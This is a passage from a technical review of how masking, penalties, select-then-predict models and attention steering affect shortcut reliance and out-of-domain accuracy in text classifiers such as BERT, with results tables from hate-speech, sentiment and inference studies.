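The three corpora, HatEval, Waseem and Dynamic, contain different kinds of hate speech. Most of the racist tweets in Waseem were no longer available by the time of the experiment, while many sexist ones remained. A classifier trained on the remaining tweets could learn false correlations, such as that words for women indicate hate and that words like "chinese" indicate harmless text. When tested on Dynamic, which covers more targets of hate, it would then label harmless texts about women as hateful and miss racist texts.

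The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over five runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, so the less common class counts as much as the other. SA stands for scaled attention, IG for integrated gradients and DL for DeepLIFT.

| Trained on → tested on | Plain BERT | Mask, SA | Mask, IG | Mask, DL | Penalise, SA | Penalise, IG | Penalise, DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
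| HatEval → Dynamic | 53.2 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| Dynamic → HatEval | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 67.5 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 52.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| Dynamic → Waseem | 60.3 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| Waseem → Dynamic | 46.7 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
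| Average | 57.3 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 |

Masking the selected tokens raised the average out-of-domain score by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and penalising them raised it by 1.1 to 1.6. With each attribution method, masking lowered the score on two dataset pairs, by one point or less each time. These were Dynamic → Waseem and Waseem → Dynamic with scaled attention, Waseem → HatEval and Dynamic → Waseem with integrated gradients, and HatEval → Waseem and Waseem → HatEval with DeepLIFT. The penalty lowered the score only once, by 1.2 points on Waseem → HatEval with DeepLIFT.

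Scaled attention did about as well as the other two methods. Their averages with the penalty differ by only 0.5 points, while the standard deviations on individual pairs range from 0.7 to 5.5. The order changed when Bose and colleagues first trained BERT to predict hidden words in unlabelled target texts. DeepLIFT then averaged 60.8, integrated gradients 59.8 and scaled attention 59.6, compared with 58.1 for the same training without D-Ref. The best reason to use scaled attention is its speed. One pass over Dynamic took 7 minutes with scaled attention, 19 with DeepLIFT and 59 with integrated gradients, compared with about 4 for plain BERT.

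Two of Bose and colleagues' baselines come close to a control, though they did not test random words. One uses DeepLIFT to penalise words whose frequencies differ between the source and target corpora, according to a chi-squared test. It averaged 58.0, 0.4 points below D-Ref with the same penalty. The other penalises a hand-made list of almost 70 terms for social groups. With scaled attention, the list averaged 58.8, compared with 58.7 for D-Ref's own selection. With each of the other two methods, the list averaged 57.6, which was 1.3 and 0.8 points below D-Ref.

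The hand-made list is the same in all three cases, but its result varied by 1.2 points with the attribution method. The attribution method in this experiment is therefore used both to choose words and to measure the influence that the penalty reduces. A good result for scaled attention could come from either use.

D-Ref also uses labelled texts from the target domain, which a classifier facing a truly unknown domain would not have. All the methods in the comparison used these 1,000 texts to choose the best version of the model, but only D-Ref used the model's errors on them to choose words. Bose and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of adding the texts to the training data. Their results support the claim that errors in a known domain help to find harmful words, but not a broader claim about new domains in general.

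### MASKER as a baseline in later work

Suprem and colleagues compared their own method, UFIT, with MASKER on false claims about COVID-19. They trained ALBERT on one of five datasets at a time and tested it on the other datasets in a collection of eleven. ALBERT scored 0.55 without fine-tuning. With MASKER, it scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.61 after training on three of the datasets, but only 0.49 and 0.53 after training on the other two, so in those two cases fine-tuning made it less accurate on new claims. With UFIT, it scored between 0.56 and 0.86.

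MASKER did much better on news from 2018 to 2021, where Suprem and colleagues trained on earlier years and tested on the next. With ALBERT, it reached accuracies of 0.85, 0.78 and 0.79, beating every method except UFIT, which reached 0.87, 0.85 and 0.88. Methods that smoothed the classifier's output without selecting keywords came fairly close to MASKER, and the best of them reached 0.84, 0.76 and 0.76.

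UFIT masks the keywords it takes from each cluster of texts, then masks random words until 15 percent of the text is masked. In a 40-token text it would mask six tokens, most of them probably random. UFIT also smooths the model's output within each cluster. Its lead over MASKER might come from better keywords, more masking of random words, or smoothing, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

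When Suprem and colleagues masked the keywords in data from the training domain, an ordinary classifier did worse than random guessing, while UFIT's accuracy held up. This suggests that attention found words that influence predictions, although a fair comparison would also mask an equal number of random words.

*The Efficiency of Pre-training with Objective Masking in Pseudo Labeling* (2025), which was inspired by MASKER, uses case studies to examine whether masking makes a topic classifier attend more to context. The examples are texts that both an unmasked model and a model with random masking got wrong, drawn from 20 that the paper's model classified correctly with low confidence. Because this selection can only include successes, it can't be used to estimate how often masking relevant words is better. Still, in one example all the models attended most to "gun", even though only one of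 them predicted the right topic.

*ReMask* (2023) provides more favourable evidence for careful selection. It masks words typical of one domain so that a text can stand in for one from another domain. On sentiment classification, it beat a baseline masking method by an average of 2 percent in one setting and 1.4 percent in another. It also beat every baseline in 10 of 12 tests in the first setting and 6 of 8 in the second. The method is meant to remove information about the domain, whether or not a classifier relies on it, and it missed some domain-specific words in texts that contained many. The results suggest that the choice of masked words can matter, but the experiments did not test whether attention weights help identify shortcuts.

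### Gains without any selection

Masking random words can by itself improve a classifier. In *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025) replaced each input token with a mask symbol with probability p during training. They trained models to identify the language of each word in texts that switch between Spanish and English, then tested them without further training on texts that switch between Nepali and English. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

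| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 73.9 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 81.9 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 80.2 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 82.6 |

With 10 percent of the tokens masked, two of the three models gained about two points on the unseen language pair, and the third stayed the same. Xu and colleagues explain the effect as a form of averaging. Each pass over a text masks different words, so training combines updates from many versions of the text, and no single word can dominate. Suppose "Spielberg" and "good" both appear in a favourable review. With a masking probability of 0.1, each word is missing from a tenth of the training passes, mostly different ones, so the classifier is pushed to learn from both.

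More masking can reduce performance. At p = 0.5, multilingual BERT was six points worse than without masking. On a task where models label each word's grammatical role, performance fell steadily as masking increased. Xu and colleagues do not report variation between runs, and identifying languages is quite different from judging sentiment. Still, a gain of two points without selecting which tokens to mask is larger than the average gain from Wang and colleagues' confirmed shortcuts. The largest model in any of these masking experiments is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about current large language models.

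Chew and colleagues avoid both selection and masking. To keep the vectors of spurious words from moving towards those of genuine words, they limit how much fine-tuning can change the pre-trained model. The simplest version freezes the model and trains only the classification layer. Another adds the penalty

Σ_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i⁰ is the value of parameter i before fine-tuning and θ_i its current value. A further version penalises changes in each token's final vector.

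The spuriousness score of "movie", the shortcut Chew and colleagues planted, fell from 67.4 to 4.8 with one of these penalties and 2.3 with the other. They report that accuracy on data without the false correlation became almost as high as on data that contained it. Both kinds of data came from the same source, so this is a test of a known shortcut and not of a new domain. Their work still offers an alternative explanation for some of MASKER's success. BERT also guesses hidden words in pre-training, so continuing to do this during fine-tuning may preserve what it learned about word meanings, whichever words MASKER hides.

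### Losing useful information

Masking can remove evidence that the classifier needs. D-Ref provides the cleanest comparison of masking with the penalty because it selects words by the same procedure for both. The penalty did better in each case, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. Bose and colleagues had expected that masking might remove substantial information. Some of the suspected words, including "vile", "ignorant" and "hating", plausibly have meanings relevant to hate. Masking removes these words from the input, whereas the penalty only reduces their influence, so the classifier can still use them in combination with other words.

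Even true shortcuts are useful in the domain they come from. Wang and colleagues masked shortcuts while training a classifier on biographies of surgeons and physicians. This reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 97.5 to 92.7 percent. The gap shrank because accuracy fell by 7.1 points for women and only 0.8 points for men. The dataset was built to link gender with profession, so a classifier that ignores gender should do worse on it. Masking the same words in both training and test data left accuracy at 97.3 percent and the gap at 4.6 points, which suggests that part of the loss in accuracy came from testing the classifier on words it had never seen in training.

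D-Ref's penalty also reduced performance on the source corpus. Averaged over the three corpora, macro-F1 fell from 71.3 to between 68.2 and 69.4, depending on the attribution method. Part of this fall comes from model selection, because Bose and colleagues chose each D-Ref model for its performance on the target corpus and plain BERT for its performance on the source. MASKER avoided most of the loss because it trains on the complete reviews as well as the masked ones. Moon and colleagues compared MASKER with a method that trains a second model to correct the errors of a keyword-dependent one. That method lowered BERT's accuracy on the original domains by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

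### When the new domain shares the shortcut

Out-of-domain accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether a model has stopped using shortcuts. If the new dataset contains the same spurious correlation as the training data, a model that stops relying on it may score lower. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question in a given text. One known shortcut is to choose an answer close to words that also appear in the question.

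Researchers took models trained on the SQuAD dataset and split its test questions into those that a given shortcut can solve and those that it cannot. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by their reliance on five shortcuts and, separately, by their accuracy on five other datasets used as out-of-domain tests.

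The agreement between the two rankings depended on the dataset. Kendall's τ was 0.81 for TriviaQA but only 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, where the two rankings ordered just 55 percent of pairs of models the same way, little better than guessing. For ordinary accuracy on SQuAD itself, τ was 0.70. Choosing the best model by NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could lead to one whose average reliance on shortcuts was 23 percent larger.

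To see whether the datasets share shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on each of them. When shortcuts were unavailable, accuracy fell by 3.2 percent for the model trained on SQuAD, 15.3 percent for the one trained on TriviaQA and 16.2 percent for the one trained on SearchQA. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA evidently rely on the same shortcuts more than the SQuAD model does. Yet TriviaQA was also the best test for exposing these shortcuts, so a test dataset that shares a shortcut with the training data can still expose it. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual text formats partly explain why some datasets were poor tests.

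The five shortcuts concern an answer's position, length or type and its overlap with the question, whereas keyword lists contain single words, so the figures do not apply directly to reviews. But the same problem could easily arise there, for example between IMDB and SST-2, which both contain film reviews. Moon and colleagues found that some keywords relate differently to the label in another domain. For example, words typical of negative IMDB reviews also appear in positive food reviews. A classifier that moves between films and food should therefore benefit from relying less on such words.

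MASKER's results fit that prediction in only one direction. Its gains were 8.3 and 12.5 points when models trained on food reviews were tested on film reviews, but only 0.7 and 1.6 points in the reverse direction. Those last two gains were smaller than the 2.1 and 2.7 points between the two film datasets, so the distance between domains cannot be the only factor. Room for improvement probably matters more, because ordinary BERT trained on film reviews already labelled about 90 percent of food reviews correctly.

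Out-of-domain performance is not always lower than in-domain performance. On HatEval's test set, a plain BERT model trained on Dynamic reached a macro-F1 of 63.3, while one trained on HatEval reached 43.3. HatEval's training and test data evidently differ a great deal.

A more direct test would compare accuracy between texts where the shortcut helps and texts where it misleads, as Štefánik and colleagues did. For "Spielberg", that means comparing accuracy on favourable and unfavourable reviews that mention him. Wang and colleagues came close to this with kitchen reviews containing confirmed shortcuts. Masking during training corrected 24 percent of the original classifier's errors on these reviews. But overall accuracy on them stayed at 99.15 percent, so the retrained classifier must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

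## What happens when models are trained on selected tokens or their attention is steered

Masking and penalties reduce a classifier's access to suspected words. Other methods favour words that seem important. Some train the classifier only on those words, while others keep the full text and add a term to the training loss that steers attention towards words people have marked. In new domains, training only on the selected words mostly lowered accuracy, while steering attention often raised it, though not for every model.

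### Classifiers that see only the selected words

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. If the classifier receives only "good" from the five-word Spielberg review, it cannot use the name directly. But the selector read the name and may have chosen "good" partly because of it.

FRESH builds such a model in stages. Jain and Wallace proposed it in 2020 with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had argued against them in the dispute over attention a year earlier.

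1. Fine-tune BERT on the full texts.
2. Score the tokens of each text with an attribution method, such as attention, and keep a fixed share of them.
3. Train a second BERT on the kept tokens alone. At test time, the first model selects and the second predicts.

HardKuma, which Bastings, Aziz and Titov introduced in 2019, trains the selector and the classifier together, so it needs no attribution method. The selector gives each word a mask value from 0 to 1, and many are exactly 0 or 1. Unlike an ordinary yes-or-no choice, this mask lets gradients pass through during training.

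Chrysostomou and Aletras tested FRESH and HardKuma on the 12 out-of-domain pairings they had used to measure faithfulness. FRESH kept 20 percent of the tokens in SST and Amazon reviews, 10 percent in Yelp reviews and 2 percent in IMDB reviews, which leaves about five words of an average IMDB review. They built HardKuma on an LSTM because BERT gave it no advantage. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over five runs.

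| Trained on → tested on | BERT, full text | FRESH, scaled attention | FRESH, attention | FRESH, DeepLIFT | FRESH, input × gradient | LSTM, full text | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 55.0 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 59.6 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 69.0 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
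| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 66.6 | 53.0 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| Music → Instruments | 61.2 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 46.0 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Music → Pantry | 64.6 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 44.8 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Pantry → Music | 59.5 | 57.7 | 54.6 | 56.2 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Pantry → Instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 63.6 | 40.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
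| Instruments → Music | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 43.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Instruments → Pantry | 68.2 | 64.5 | 56.3 | 63.1 | 44.6 | 61.1 | 59.5 |
| Average | 75.3 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 52.9 | 63.0 | 60.8 |

The table omits integrated gradients because several of its published scores match another method's exactly, including the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error.

Keeping only the selected words lowered FRESH's score by an average of 5.4 points with scaled attention and 12.9 with raw attention. Scaled attention beat raw attention in 11 of the 12 pairings, so the gradient matters as much here as in the faithfulness tests. The exception was the classifier trained on Yelp and tested on SST, whose score fell to 59.3 with scaled attention. In the SST sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the model trained on Yelp gave most of its scaled attention to "behavior", a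 word Chrysostomou and Aletras consider more typical of restaurant reviews. SST sentences average 17 words, so FRESH keeps only three or four words from a typical sentence, and one poor choice can remove most of the evidence.

On IMDB itself, about five words per review were enough for a score of 87.9, compared with 91.1 for the full text. The selected words may have helped partly by revealing the first model's prediction to the second model. Scaled attention measures importance for the class that the first model predicts. If a review contains both "great" and "awful" and the first model predicts "positive", the selection will tend to include "great", and the second model can reproduce that prediction. This cannot explain the whole result, because input times gradient also depends on the predicted class and did far worse.

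Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models are often comparable with full-text models out of domain, because significance tests found no significant difference in nine of the 12 pairings for HardKuma and five for FRESH with scaled attention. But a difference can also be insignificant because scores vary widely between runs. When trained on SST and tested on IMDB, HardKuma scored 6.2 points below the full-text LSTM, but the standard deviation between its runs was 15.1, so the difference was not significant. HardKuma's largest gain over the full-text model came when they were trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, where both did worse than random guessing.

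The paper reports no FRESH classifier trained on randomly selected words, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the remaining accuracy depends on which words are selected. The results do show that a faithful method does not necessarily select the best words for training. For the model trained on pantry reviews, DeepLIFT scored below random on comprehensiveness in all three domains, yet its FRESH classifiers came within 1.5 points of those based on scaled attention. Across all 18 pairings, including in-domain ones, faithfulness scores and FRESH performance were not consistently correlated.

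Agreement between domains did not identify the best words either. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared how models trained on different domains ranked the words in the same texts. Input times gradient produced strongly correlated rankings but the worst FRESH classifiers, while scaled attention produced weakly correlated rankings and the best classifiers. They interpret a low correlation as a sign that the models rely less on spurious words. That is hard to accept, because two models that both relied on robust words should agree more. The rankings from input times gradient may agree because they reflect properties of the word vectors that fine-tuning hardly changes.

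### Choosing features before choosing words

A token's vector can mix useful and misleading information, and a method that keeps or drops whole words cannot separate the two. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *IMO*, therefore select entries of the vectors first and weigh the tokens afterwards. Their method needs labelled data from only one domain. For the last layer of a pre-trained encoder, it works as follows:

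1. Learn a weight r_k and a threshold s_k for each entry k of the token vectors. The mask value m_k equals r_k if |r_k| ≥ s_k, and 0 otherwise.
2. Multiply every token vector h_i by the mask, entry by entry, to get e_i = h_i ⊙ m.
3. Score each token by a_i = m · e_i.
4. Classify the text from the weighted sum v = Σ a_i e_i.

A penalty, Σ exp(−s_k), pushes the thresholds up so that the mask removes more entries. Suppose "good" has the vector (2, 1, 0.5), "Spielberg" has (0.2, 0.1, 3), and the mask is (0.9, 0.8, 0). The mask removes the third entry, where "Spielberg" has its largest value, and the scores are 2.26 for "good" and 0.23 for "Spielberg". Unlike ordinary attention weights, these scores can be negative and need not sum to one.

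Feng and colleagues learn the mask for the top layer first, freeze it, and then move down one layer at a time. They use held-out data from the training domain to choose how many layers to mask. Learning the masks one layer at a time matters a great deal, because learning them all at once gave an average out-of-domain accuracy of 71.9 percent on sentiment datasets, far below that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

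They removed the masks, the token attention, or both to see what each part contributes. The table gives average out-of-domain results, measured by accuracy for sentiment and macro-F1 for the other tasks. The news task tests transfer between headlines and article descriptions, and the dialogue task tests transfer from Chinese conversations written by ChatGPT to ones written by people.

| Task | Neither | Attention only | Masks only | Both |
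|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 12 pairings | 85.9 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 91.8 |
| News topics | 77.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| Chinese dialogues | 30.3 | 34.4 | 32.7 | 37.3 |

Token attention added about three points on sentiment, with or without the masks, and 2.8 to 5.7 points on the other tasks. Learning to weigh tokens helped in new domains even though the model was trained on only one. The gain was especially useful when labelled data were scarce. With only 1,000 Amazon reviews for training, the full method averaged 88.2 percent on three other sentiment datasets, compared with 68.4 percent without masks and attention.

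The ablation tests whether an attention component improves the classifier, not whether high-scoring tokens are robust. Feng and colleagues show heat maps that highlight "good", "great", "horrible" and "slow", but these are evidence only of plausibility. They tested the masks more directly by retraining the classification layer on only the vector entries that the masks had removed. This classifier still reached 89.0 percent accuracy on Yelp but lost 11.2 points on tweets, while the full method reached 95.9 percent and lost 4.3 points. The discarded entries evidently carried information that transferred less well. A similar test of the attention component would train a classifier on the lowest-scoring tokens.

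### Pulling attention towards words people marked

Unlike these methods, *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) uses outside knowledge about which words should matter. The knowledge comes from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people explain the correct label for each pair of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes a wet brown dog swimming towards the camera and the second describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" are marked as words that should matter.

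If n tokens match a marked word, each gets a target d_i = 1/n, and all other tokens get 0. The training loss becomes

L = L_label + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

Here a_hi is the attention weight from [CLS] to token i in head h of the last layer, H is the number of heads steered, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The word "dog" occurs in both sentences, so this pair has four marked tokens, each with a target of 0.25. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the separator [SEP] and 0.05 to each marked token, the sum for that head is 0.80. If it gives 0.2 to each of these five tokens, the sum falls to 0.05. People's explanations are used only in this loss, and at test time the model receives only the two sentences.

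Stacey and colleagues ran BERT with 25 random seeds. They also trained it on attention targets shuffled within each sentence, to check whether any added constraint on attention would help. The table gives accuracy in percent. SNLI-hard contains test pairs that a model shown only the second sentence gets wrong, and MNLI contains pairs from other sources.

| Attention targets | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI, average of two test sets |
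|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.77 | 79.36 | 72.40 |
| Shuffled | 89.50 | 78.84 | 71.37 |
| Marked words | 90.17 | 80.15 | 73.28 |

Steering attention towards marked words improved accuracy by 0.4 points on SNLI and 0.9 on MNLI. Steering it towards shuffled words made accuracy worse than no steering, so the choice of words made a difference of about 1.9 points on MNLI. This is a stricter control than MASKER's experiment provides, because the shuffled targets keep the same loss, number of marked tokens and division of attention between the two sentences. That division could have affected accuracy, since steering all 12 heads raised the share of last-layer attention on the first sentence and the separator after it from 23 percent in ordinary BERT to 51 percent. But the shuffled targets should produce a similar shift, and they did not improve accuracy.

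The gains did not extend to every dataset. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on HANS but fell by 0.4 points on ANLI, a dataset of examples written to defeat models, though the fall was not statistically significant. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, steering improved SNLI accuracy only from 92.59 to 92.69 percent. Steering three of the 12 heads worked better than steering all of them, perhaps because the other heads do something useful that the targets disrupt.

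Training with the same human explanations can improve results on the training domain without improving them elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues also tested LIREx, a chain of four models that generates written explanations and uses them to predict the label. Their BERT version gained 1.0 point on SNLI, the training domain, but lost 0.9 on MNLI.

### Other scores and ready-made word lists

A training loss can steer gradients as well as attention. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using BigBird, a transformer for long texts, and several formulas for the distance between a model's scores and the human marks. This is a different group from the Joshi, Pan and He who defined spuriousness. The table gives results for models trained on SST or e-SNLI with the mean absolute difference, the formula that worked best on sentiment. "Other sentiment" is the average accuracy on Amazon,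 Yelp and long film reviews, and the last two columns are macro-F1.

| Scores steered | SST | Other sentiment | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.9 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 94.4 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient | 94.1 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 52.4 |

Steering barely changed accuracy on SST but added more than three points on the other sentiment datasets. Attention and input-times-gradient did equally well on those datasets, and input-times-gradient did better on MNLI. Human marks can therefore improve transfer without using attention weights. These figures are less certain than those of Stacey and colleagues because each comes from three runs. On long film reviews, where the gains were largest, the unsteered model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

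Choosing the wrong score or formula can also make results worse. UNIREX, which trains a separate model to score the tokens, had a lower average than the unsteered model on the sentiment datasets other than SST with four of the six formulas. When tokens were scored by input times gradient, a formula that only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones gave the best MNLI score, 55.3, but lowered accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8 to 84.5 percent.

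Joshi and colleagues also tested models on contrast sets, in which people edit a review so that its correct label changes. A model succeeds only if it labels the original and all the edited versions correctly. Steering attention raised the success rate on IMDB reviews from 73.9 to 81.3 percent. A classifier that relies on words the editor left alone, such as a director's name, should fail this test, so it measures reliance on shortcuts more directly than accuracy on a new dataset does.

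Marking every training text takes a lot of work, so the same study also tried marking any word that appeared in two existing dictionaries of sentiment words. Steering attention towards those words gave an average of 93.6 percent on the other sentiment datasets, compared with 94.4 percent for individual marks. With input times gradient, both kinds of mark gave an average of 94.0 percent. A general dictionary contains "good" but not "Spielberg", so it supplies the outside knowledge that a list based on attention weights lacks. However, on artificial tests of specific abilities, most models steered with the dictionaries failed more often than the unsteered one.

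### Gains that depend on the model

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested attention steering on four models and 14 task versions, including sentiment, hate speech, sentence pairs and argument mining. Averaged over three runs, steering improved F1 scores in about half of all combinations: on six of the 14 versions for BERT, eight for ModernBERT, and seven and six for the small generative models Pythia and GPT-Neo.

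The best cross-domain result came from argument mining, where a model judges whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. BERT's ratio was 1.01 when the test sentences covered the same topics as the training sentences, and 1.14 when they covered new topics. A ratio of 1.14 would mean an F1 score rising from 0.60 to 0.68, for example. Marks that separate the argument from its topic may help here because a classifier can otherwise learn each topic's vocabulary instead.

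None of the other three models gained on new topics. On familiar topics, ModernBERT's ratio was 1.01, with a confidence interval consistent with no improvement, and Pythia and GPT-Neo did not gain either. Kamp and colleagues had expected steering to suit BERT and ModernBERT better because their tokens can attend in both directions. ModernBERT's failure to gain on new topics suggests that this is not the main reason for BERT's large gain. BERT's result therefore needs repeating before anyone treats it as typical. All four models have at most 160 million parameters.

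Kamp and colleagues also used sufficiency to measure how informative the marks were, and found that marks that were sufficient on their own did not reliably lead to better classification after steering. Faithfulness scores had not predicted which attribution method would work best in FRESH either. For hate speech, steering mostly worked better with all the words that at least one annotator had marked than with only those that every annotator had marked.

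Attention can also be steered without marking any words. Giuseppe Attanasio and colleagues proposed entropy-based attention regularisation in 2022 as a way of reducing bias without a list of sensitive terms. Entropy measures how evenly a set of weights is spread:

H = −Σ_j α_j log α_j

For four tokens, attention weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy H of 0.17, while equal weights have the maximum, 1.39. Adding −λH to the training loss therefore favours heads that draw on more of the context. Kamp and colleagues report that this approach reduced unintended gender bias in hate speech detection and favoured generalisation to other domains. If so, part of the benefit of steering might come from preventing attention from concentrating on a few words, regardless of which words they are. The shuffled control shows that this was not enough for BERT on sentence pairs, but the result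 could differ for hate speech.

### Does steering change what the model relies on?

Higher attention to the marked words does not prove that a model relies more on them and less on shortcuts, which is the usual explanation for gains from steering. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to keep using gendered words while giving them almost no attention. A classifier could equally do the opposite, meeting its targets by giving "good" a large weight in the last layer while information about "Spielberg" reaches [CLS] by another route. Accuracy in a new domain could then improve for a different reason, such as changes in the lower layers. When Stacey and colleagues steered three heads in the last layer, the share of attention that the layer below gave to the first sentence rose from 31 to 55 percent, although they did not steer that layer directly.

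Testing the usual explanation requires a measure of reliance on the marked words that was not part of the training loss. For example, researchers could delete those words from the input and compare the effect on the prediction before and after steering. Pedro Ferreira, Ivan Titov and Wilker Aziz examined steering with attribution methods in 2025 and, according to Kamp and colleagues, found that guiding a model with human marks does not necessarily improve out-of-domain classification. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for improved accuracy and for greater reliance on the marked words.

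Attention can be useful for training even when it is a poor detector of shortcuts. Detection relies on the weights of a finished model, so it works only if they reflect what the model uses. Steering requires only that changing the weights during training changes the rest of the network in a useful way. People supply the knowledge of which words matter. In Stacey and colleagues' experiment, the unsteered model's attention would have been a very poor source of keywords, with an F1 score of 0.03 out of 100 for predicting which words people had highlighted in the first sentence. Steering the attention with a training loss raised the score to 56.9 on new examples.

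Steering can even make attention worse for detecting which words a classifier relies on. If the loss rewards attention to "good" and penalises attention to "Spielberg", a later heat map will highlight "good" whether or not the classifier still uses the name. An auditor would need to know about the training loss before interpreting the map, and would do better to swap the name and check whether the prediction changes.

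Steered scores can become more faithful, however, at least in image classifiers. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from gradients. The paper calls this map the model's attention, although it does not consist of attention weights. The researchers added λ(β − α) to the training loss, where α is the average heat inside the object's outline and β is the average outside it. To test faithfulness, they removed the hottest pixels first and measured how fast the model's confidence fell, then restored the pixels to a blank image in the same order. The area under the confidence curve was 39 percent lower for removal and 35 percent higher for restoration than in models steered by rough outlines from another AI system. Both differences indicate more faithful maps.

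Accuracy improved much less, averaging 88.7 percent with the exact outlines and 87.5 percent with the rough ones across six models and three datasets. The exact outlines gave the higher accuracy in only about half of the cases. For MaxViT, the most accurate of the six on pet photographs, using exact outlines instead of rough ones raised the overlap between heat map and animal from 5 to 74 percent, while accuracy fell slightly from 94.3 to 94.1 percent. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so these figures do not show whether the more faithful models would do better in a new domain.
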